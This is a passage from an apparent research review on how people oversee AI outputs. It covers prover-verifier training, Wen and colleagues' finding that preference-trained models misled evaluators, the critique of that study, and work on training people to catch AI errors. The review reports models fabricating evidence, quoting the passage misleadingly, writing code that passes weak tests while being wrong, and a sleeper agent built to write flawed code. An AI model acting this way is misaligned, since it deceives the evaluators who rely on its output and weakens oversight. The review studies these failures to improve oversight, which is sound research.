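Unlike training on approval alone, the main version never gave the helpful prover a positive reward for a wrong solution, however convincing it was. When the researchers instead rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it could score well while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right. Further rounds generally made the verifier harder to exploit, because the researchers added the prover's solutions, correctly labeled, to the verifier's training examples.

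Over the rounds of the main version, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and many more were correct. The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them, although this comes from a pilot study with design problems. Both results suggest that solutions that a small model accepts also tend to convince people in a hurry.

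The method worked only when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong. Verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power were suitable. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with an equal-sized verifier, the solutions were accurate but hard to check. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work at all. If so, there may be no way to make some outputs of very capable systems checkable by people.

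Training a model to write solutions that are easier to check also made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest that it could be avoided by having a second model rewrite the first model's solutions.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver to get the right answer, then a translator to rewrite its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Translation lost almost no accuracy, which went from 57.0% on the test problems to 56.9%. Their own version of the original method reached only 22.3%, possibly in part because it left the model no room to reason before writing its proof.

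Kim and Lee say that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily. The missing test matters most when the solver is wrong, because the translator then has to present a wrong answer. A clear layout might expose the mistake, or it might make the answer more convincing, as extra references did for the evaluators in the Oliveira study.

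Both methods also need problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school maths but scarce in the areas where overseers most need help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on checkable problems will also write more checkable answers elsewhere, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

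## The main experiment on misled evaluators and the challenge to it

In theory, training on human approval should favour errors that raters miss. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this by comparing how well people judged a model's outputs before and after it had preference training. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive people or by training them on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce the same behaviour unintentionally, and called this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). Critics later examined the code and questioned how ordinary the training had been.

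### Two tasks and three rewards

Both tasks had known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Each question originally had four answers, but the researchers kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the other task, APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

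The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They tried three ways of scoring:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
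- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from the votes of Chatbot Arena users.
- For programming, a simple rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The programming rule stands in for human raters because the researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The evaluators' verdicts correlated less with whether the programs were correct (0.49), so their approval depended more on a couple of easy tests than on whether the program worked.

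### The evaluators and their time limits

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to read about a fifth of an average passage, so they mostly had to search for the relevant part. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program.

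The researchers started with 45 freelancers and 20 programmers. After ten practice items, they dropped people who were very inaccurate, agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or seemed to be submitting a chatbot's work. They also paid more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical paid raters.

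For each task, people judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after preference training. They did not know which version had produced an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice. Both versions were right on about 100 of the questions and both were wrong on about 100 others. The false approval rate was calculated only from questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained model could not look more misleading just because it had failed on different questions.

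### More approval without more correct answers

Preference training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's verdicts a lot.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, all outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
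| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the increase in errors | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The other figures suggest that the false approval rate rose for some reason other than people becoming more lenient. Each extra approval adds an error if the output is wrong and removes one if it is correct. So if correctness stayed the same, half the sum of the changes in approvals and errors gives the number of extra wrong outputs approved, and half the difference gives the number of extra correct ones.

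For every 100 programs, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong ones, but the number of correct ones they approved did not rise. For reading answers, they approved about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer correct ones with the task-specific reward, and 8 more wrong ones and 1 more correct one with the general reward. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have approved more correct outputs too, so their sensitivity (d') must have fallen. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

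Wen and colleagues describe this as training that "weakens humans' ability to evaluate". The same people judged both versions' outputs, and the trained models' errors were harder for them to spot. The quoted wording could wrongly suggest that these people lost a skill.

The evaluators don't seem to have put less effort into checking the trained models' output. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Time is less informative for the reading task, because people used the full three minutes for both versions, so the limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend.

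People also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often gave a wrong answer the highest confidence rating, 100%. For programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because the students knew that the problems were hard and that they could easily miss a bug.

The programming result has the weakest statistical support of the three. It comes from ten evaluators, and its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The significance tests also check only whether a few unusually gullible evaluators could explain the results, not whether a second training run would produce an equally misleading model.

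### A misleading argument and a misleading program

One reading question was about the effect of redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct answer was that it could improve publications overall. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that it would give publishers more money.

Before preference training, the model defended this with a loose argument about what publishers might do with the money. Afterwards, it gave what looked like quotations from economic studies, with estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. Wen and colleagues call this evidence fabricated, although the two estimates match those in a real 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan. An evaluator approved the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. But the figures were about national economies,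 not publishers' income, so they did not support the answer.

According to Wen and colleagues, both versions tended to invent evidence, but evaluators sometimes found the earlier version's evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. That version also sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and made subtler reasoning errors. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotes.

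In one programming problem, people queue to buy 25-rouble cinema tickets, and each person has a single 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The program must work out whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. A correct program would keep track of the notes in the till.

The model's first program read the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two. Evaluators easily spotted this, since it was the kind of fault they often looked for first. The program written after training checked for this but still relied partly on the notes of recent customers. With no obvious fault to find, an evaluator wrote five tests and was misled when the program passed them all.

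In another example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version passed 58.3%. The earlier version's mistake was easy to find, though, because its structure was clear. Across the study, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which were much like the ones the model had learned to pass.

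### Training on correctness, and a detector that failed

The training procedure itself might have made outputs misleading, regardless of what it rewarded. To check this, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

The models became more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, training did not reward good explanations, and the model's arguments often left people unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The results suggest that the imperfect rewards caused most of the misleading behaviour. They also differ from those of the OpenAI study of school maths, in which rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder to check, so the effect on people seems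 to depend on the task.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the errors that people missed. They used a probe, which is a way to check a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) for signs of a property. Other researchers had built this very simple probe from two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it is not. The difference between the model's activations for the two texts gave a direction, and the probe scored each program by how far the model's activations for it pointed in that direction.

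This probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write subtly flawed code when a trigger appeared in its instructions. Its AUROC was 99.3%, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. Their best version still worked on the sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on their own trained model.

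The probe may have had nothing to find. A sleeper agent has to recognise its trigger, so its activations probably differ whenever it is about to write flawed code. But a model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. The failure of one kind of probe on one small model doesn't rule out others, but it shows that success at detecting deliberately induced deception may not carry over to unintended errors.

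### What the critics found in the code

The main challenge came from researchers who had planned to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward. They reproduced the pattern in the training data, where the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

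The code had cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 could not have handled every story in full, but its limit was 4,096 tokens, more than eight times as many. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. Some of these judgments may be wrong, but GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

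The reward models could not check the answers against the story either, because during reinforcement learning both received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. They could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one or detect when an answer contradicted the text. The task-specific reward model had not received the stories during its training on human verdicts either.

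For most questions, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could teach the model little except to write persuasively. Preference training has the same effect on problems that are too hard for a model, but these problems were hard only because the researchers had withheld most of the story, which a developer would normally fix after noticing it.

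Readers of the original paper could not easily have known any of this, because it doesn't mention that the stories were shortened. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues regard the missing text as a set of major bugs, and argue that the experiment resembles the deliberately induced deception that Wen and colleagues set out to avoid.

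Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. Carroll, one of the critics, had co-written the study in which models learned to manipulate the few simulated users who rewarded manipulation. The critics doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers use paid annotators, as they usually do.

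### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, reading with the general reward, after making three main changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with about eight billion parameters that can process much longer texts. Finally, they had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions to emphasise evidence and quotations that matched the story.

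Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at around 50%. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. The new model sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer, and one training curve starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

They then ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a set-up, to find out how much the full story had contributed. They went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without a story, but kept the new model and the new instructions.

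| | Model and instructions | Text available | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2, answers first | Start of the story for the model, none for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, reasons first | Start of the story for the model, none for the reward model | Near chance | No |
| All changes | Llama 3.1, reasons first | Full story for both | 72% | No |

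The last two rows show that the full story made a large difference to accuracy. A model that could find the right answer learned to give it, even when the reward model was trained on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users.

The ablation does less to explain the original problem. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and write that it was "entirely due to" the missing text. But reward hacking also disappeared in the ablation, where the same text was still missing, so the change of model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. The researchers did not test those two changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it would depend on an old model or on particular instructions. That seems fair, but it differs from their claim that the missing text was entirely to blame. Giving Llama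 2 as much of each story as it could handle would have been a more direct test.

Their definition is also narrower than what Wen and colleagues reported, which was that human evaluators approved more outputs while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance, as it did in the ablation, could still become more persuasive, and only a test with human evaluators could show whether it had.

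The rerun included no human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the new models' mistakes were. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes mistakes, and these could be harder to spot than before even though there are fewer of them. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would have to exploit its reward model before it could exploit people in the same way. That makes a large effect on people less likely, but a model can improve its answers and still learn to make its remaining mistakes more convincing.

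They did not rerun the task-specific reading set-up, though they see no reason to think it would be free of the same problems. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight powerful graphics processors, and the team had a small academic computing budget.

### Why the programming result holds up better

The programming rewards came from running the programs on two tests, not from a reward model that lacked the relevant text, so a reward always meant that the program had done something right. The programs the students judged were written under weaker constraints than the reading answers.

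However, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model that risks running out of space may learn to write denser code, which could help explain why people found the programs hard to read. A model that sees only part of a problem might also write complicated code to cover cases it can't rule out. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not test this.

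The comparison with training on correctness gives some further reason to doubt it. If that run used the same length limits, as seems likely, the limits alone were not enough to make programs so misleading. The difference was that its reward came from all the tests instead of two easy ones.

The programming set-up has another limitation that longer inputs would not fix. Its reward was a rule that imitated evaluators who write a few simple tests, not a model of their preferences. The experiment shows that a model trained to pass a weak check can also get past people who use a similar check. This matters for any overseer who relies on quick tests, but the experiment may overstate the effect when raters also read the code or use different methods from one another.

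### The reply from the original researchers

A longer version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. The team does not dispute that the stories were shortened or that the reward models never received them, but argues that both conditions can be realistic.

They say that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs short. The largest AI companies may afford training on long texts, but many others might not. This explains how the problem could arise in practice, but not why the code used only about an eighth of the length that Llama 2 could handle. It also makes the findings less relevant to the most capable systems, whose developers have the most computing power.

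They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. Such raters exist, and they will become more common as people oversee longer and more technical work. But the human verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study that set no time limit. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in that study also could not read the whole story, but had help that the reward model did not. Some saw two sides debate the question, and a tool told them which quotations appeared in the text.

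The argument about raters also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained. A rater who can't check a source may still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones if the model can read the source and quote it accurately, which the model in this experiment usually could not do.

The original researchers also dispute that the deception was intentional. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that using a reward that a model can exploit is not the same as deliberately trying to make it misbehave, since many ordinary rewards can be exploited. They call intention "a spectrum" and describe their system as a model organism, a model that researchers create to study a particular failure under controlled conditions.

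A bug is not an instruction to deceive, but the dispute over intention matters less than what other developers can learn from the experiment. The paper described its methods as "a standard RLHF pipeline". A model organism can show that a failure is possible without showing that it is common. The reading experiments are better evidence that the failure is possible, because most of the text was missing.

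### Three claims to keep apart

People often cite the experiment to support several claims, each of which needs different evidence. The narrowest claim is that these trained models fooled these evaluators, and the critique leaves it largely intact. The evaluators were people who were paid to be accurate and did not know which version they were judging. Missing text during training may explain why the models became misleading, but it doesn't change how often people approved the models' mistakes. The programming result is statistically weaker than the other two, and all three results apply only to small models and to people working under tight time limits.

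The reading experiments now provide little support for the broader claim that ordinary preference training produces models like these, because most developers would try to give a model the information it needs to answer. The programming experiment provides somewhat more support, although it used two tests in place of human ratings. The rerun is evidence against the claim with respect to accuracy, but it covers only one set-up and doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more convincing.

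Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, and all four kinds became more common in a test called Marketplace. This supports the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show that people became worse at finding errors, because a satisfaction rating doesn't measure whether someone noticed a false claim. Yang and colleagues compared three open models and found that preference training had small and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, which suggests that the outcome depends on how developers carry out the training.

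As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment. A useful replication would use a current model that can read all the relevant material, train it on ordinary human preferences, and measure false approvals separately from accuracy. It would also need several training runs, so that the results didn't depend on one model's quirks.

The experiment did not test the claim that practice with feedback would not help people catch these errors, because it did not compare people with and without feedback training. Evaluators completed ten practice items, but mainly to learn the interface and to let the researchers screen them. The results therefore show only how often these evaluators missed errors with the experience they had.

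Some of the errors had cues that evaluators might learn to use. Evaluators on the reading task could have searched the passage for a suspicious quotation, and programmers could have become warier of tangled code that passed a few easy tests. Either habit might help, or it might just make people reject more correct outputs. Wen and colleagues recommend studying people with different levels of ability and asking for more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong verdict, but they did not try either.

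## Training people to notice AI errors

Training people to catch an AI system's errors could teach two skills. People might learn where a model tends to fail, such as in arithmetic, and use this to decide when to rely on it. Or they might learn to recognise flaws in a particular output, as when a programmer reads a function and notices that it mishandles an empty list.

Anticipating a model's failure requires a cue in the question, which a person can use before the model answers, while recognising a flawed answer requires a cue in the answer itself. Someone who knows that a model gets a third of statistics questions wrong has good reason to check all its statistics answers, but doesn't know which ones are wrong. Researchers have mostly tried to teach people to anticipate failures, although an overseer who has to approve or reject an output needs to recognise them.

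### Learning where a model tends to fail

Early studies called this kind of teaching onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The passages covered 11 topics, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, so the researchers knew exactly what people should learn about it.

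Participants worked through nine teaching questions. For each one, they either answered or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting questions and some typical words from the topic, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. They then took a 15-question test with no feedback. The test didn't show the AI's answers, so participants had to predict whether the AI would be right.

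Only 25 of the 50 people who received this teaching wrote the correct rules, which took the form "the AI is good (or bad) at this topic". The others wrote rules that were irrelevant, too broad or too narrow. On a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, the group averaged 58.2. An untaught group averaged 57.6 but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers during the test.

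People who wrote correct rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who didn't. The rules may have helped, or people who are good at working out such rules may also be better at answering questions about a passage. On topics the teaching had not covered, the taught group scored about the same as the untaught group (70.9 and 72.9, with wide margins of error). There was no pattern to carry over to new topics, because the researchers had chosen at random which topics the AI would fail on.

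*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a later study, used real models and had software look for the patterns. The software grouped similar items on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In one task, people decided whether blurred road images contained a traffic light, with help from an AI that drew a box around any light it detected. During onboarding, they judged an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and read a description of the example's group.

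People who had this onboarding got 82.6% of the test images right, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI without it. The AI alone got 79.0%. People who had a simpler version, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, got 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no onboarding. The gap between the two versions could be chance, so it isn't clear that the descriptions helped.

Onboarding had no effect when people used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to help answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They scored 74.4% with onboarding and 75.0% without. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that people could have learned from the onboarding without scoring higher. Someone may know that GPT-3.5 is likely to get an algebra question wrong and still be unable to answer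 it themselves.

They therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. They reused the MMLU questions and the descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses from the earlier study. Their 20 participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Each participant judged 20 questions, answering "use AI", "don't use AI" or "uncertain". The participants then learned the descriptions, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again.

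Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points among those with graduate-level training in computer science and by 20 points among the rest. Results varied greatly between subjects, as this selection shows.

| Questions about | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
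|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Anything that no description covered | 0% | 63% |

The descriptions mentioned nearly all of the subjects where people improved, and none of the four where they got worse (moral scenarios, statistics, machine learning and anatomy). People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions they didn't cover. One description said that the model usually did well on sociology questions. After reading it, people predicted only 3 failures on moral scenarios, down from 16, perhaps because they thought moral questions belonged under sociology. Another description warned about mathematical questions, and people became too pessimistic about the model's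 performance on statistics and machine learning. So a rule that is true of one subject can make people worse at judging a related one.

The last row of the table also makes the overall gain less impressive. For five of the 20 questions, the right response was to recognise that no description applied. Nobody did this before the teaching, when they had no descriptions to apply. The rise from 0% to 63% on this quarter of the questions adds about 16 points to the average score, roughly the whole gain. On the other 15 questions, gains in some subjects and losses in others must have nearly cancelled out. This estimate from published averages suggests that people learned the descriptions without becoming much better overall at predicting the model's failures.

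The descriptions may have been part of the problem. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic ways of finding a model's known weak spots, and an AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the results matched those weak spots. The method that produced the descriptions never averaged above 3.25, while simply showing a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often came close to 4.

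Better descriptions would still help only if a model's errors cluster in a few recognisable places. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a group of questions is worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

They applied these to 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one required, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three, excluding one skill on which accuracy was zero. GPT-3.5 had five such weak spots, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who knew that weak spot perfectly would still encounter most of GPT-4o's errors elsewhere. A lower threshold would add more weak spots, but people would have to distrust many more correct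 answers. If errors keep becoming more scattered as models improve, knowing where a model tends to fail will become less useful, and overseers will depend more on recognising individual errors.

### Recognising a flawed output

Very few experiments train people to recognise flawed outputs. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained people to spot a language model's hallucinations, faulty code or wrong medical advice by giving them feedback on each answer, and then tested them on new kinds of error. The traffic-light study comes closest, because people saw the AI's answer during practice and found out each time whether it was right. But checking for a traffic light in a blurred photograph is much simpler than checking a program or a diagnosis.

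In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and why they make mistakes, discussed common problems in the models' answers, and practised improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The workshop had not used these problems, so the test measured whether the lessons carried over to new material.

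Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. Half of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a poor answer. Pupils who had attended the workshop rejected 48.5% of the incomplete prompts and 25.6% of the complete ones, compared with 33.3% and 20.8% for pupils who had not. With incomplete prompts as the signal, d' was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without. The workshop pupils were also warier of complete prompts, and the difference in how well the two groups told the prompts apart was not statistically significant (p = 0.228).

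Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. In the workshop group, these judgements depended more on whether the prompt was complete than they did in the other group (odds ratio 2.52, p = 0.012). Clerc and colleagues take this as a sign of more accurate evaluation. But a pupil who noticed that information was missing from the prompt could have doubted the answer without finding anything wrong in it. Also, the analysis included only answers to prompts that pupils had accepted, and the workshop had changed which prompts they accepted.

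The groups may also have differed from the start, because the school assigned whole classes by timetable. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop may well have made pupils more careful. After accepting an incomplete prompt, those who attended asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The evidence that they became better at recognising wrong answers is weaker.

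Other studies help people find errors without training them. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing people web search results helped them detect hallucinations but also lowered their opinion of the system. Search results can expose a plausible invented fact that readers could not detect from the text alone, however much they practiced.

Knowing the subject helps people recognise errors, but may not be enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%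 and 45.5%.

These readers could usually rate a mammogram correctly, so many of their mistakes probably came from trusting the AI's suggestion over what they could see. Teaching them more about mammograms might not have helped much. Practicing on cases where the AI was wrong, and then seeing the correct rating, might have helped more, but the experiment did not test this.

### Planting flaws to get labels

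Training studies may be scarce partly because correct answers are hard to obtain. Planting flaws can supply those answers, and airports have long done something similar with a technique called threat image projection. During real screening, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. Real threats are so rare that a screener might otherwise go years without such feedback.

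Experiments on AI oversight have started to use planted errors to measure how well people check AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Since the person planting errors controls their size, a training course could start with obvious errors and gradually make them subtler.

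A planted error also has a known location, so *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asks people which step of a model's reasoning contains the error. They can also answer that there is no error or that they can't tell. People who merely feel suspicious get credit for detecting an error but not for locating it. The study also rotates the errors between participants, so some people see a piece of material with an error and others see it without one. This lets researchers measure false alarms as well as hits, and a training course could use the same design to give feedback on both.

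*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with planted bugs to critique other models' code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it during a review. During training, raters could check whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist.

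### From planted flaws to natural ones

Learning to find planted flaws is useful to an overseer only if the skill carries over to errors that nobody planted. Research on X-ray screening gives some reason to doubt that it will. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people practise finding knives in X-ray images of bags. They improved, but did worse when the researchers switched to knives of unfamiliar shapes, so some of what they had learned was specific to the knives they had practised on. Practice had made them better at recognising the targets but no better at searching the bags.

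The CriticGPT study offers more encouraging evidence, though about a model rather than people. The researchers trained CriticGPT on planted bugs but also tested it on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made in ordinary use. Raters preferred its critiques of these to human-written ones in 63% of cases, so the training does not seem to have limited it to finding planted bugs. But the natural test set came from bugs that earlier reviewers had found, so it could not include bugs that nobody had noticed, which matter most for overseeing a more capable system.

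Planted flaws can differ from natural ones. A person who inserts a bug usually changes one part of a sound program. A model's own error may run through the whole program, as in the cinema-ticket solution from the Wen study, where no single line is obviously out of place. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can spread over many lines, but did not study such cases. Preference training may increase the difference, because it can favour errors that raters miss, while a person planting errors can only use kinds they have thought of.

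Asking a model to produce the errors doesn't remove the problem. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that hallucinations generated for a benchmark inevitably differ from those in real conversations. Similarly, a software probe that had worked on a deliberately trained sleeper agent failed in the Wen study. Neither result shows that people trained on artificial errors would fail on natural ones, but doing well on artificial errors isn't enough to assume they would succeed.

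The way a course plants errors can also teach the wrong lesson. In the workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), children built their own chatbots, and the software secretly rewrote some of the chatbots' replies to be wrong but still fluent. It did this only while another model rated a child's instructions to the chatbot as unclear, vague or inconsistent. The older children reported being more aware of hallucinations afterwards. But a child could also have wrongly concluded that any chatbot with clear instructions can be trusted, because that was nearly true in the exercise.

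An experiment could test whether feedback on planted errors helps people catch real ones. Researchers could have two groups practice on the same planted errors, give feedback to only one, and then test both on expert-confirmed errors that models made in ordinary use. The test would also need correct outputs, to measure false alarms. It should include types of error missing from the course, because a gain only on familiar types would be of limited use with a new model.

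### When flaws are rare

Most training courses and experiments contain many more flaws than overseers of a good system would meet. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images modelled on luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

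Haste may explain part of the effect. After hundreds of images without a target, people get used to pressing the "no" key and may press it before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Letting reviewers reopen a recent approval would be an easy precaution, but it wouldn't help someone who had stopped expecting flaws and never looked closely.

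When flaws are rare, most of a reviewer's flags can also be false alarms, however attentive the reviewer is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, and a reviewer catches 65% of the flawed outputs but also flags 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer then flags 65 flawed outputs and 990 sound ones, so only about one flag in 16 is right. Even if the reviewer caught all 100 flawed outputs, about nine flags in ten would still be wrong unless the false-alarm rate also fell.

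A reviewer whose flags are nearly always wrong is likely to become more reluctant to raise them. The table shows what would happen if the reviewer cut false alarms to 2% without getting better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

| | Original cut-off | More reluctant to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 990 of 9,900 (10%) | 198 of 9,900 (2%) |
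| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 15% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 90% | 97% |
| d' | 1.67 | 1.67 |

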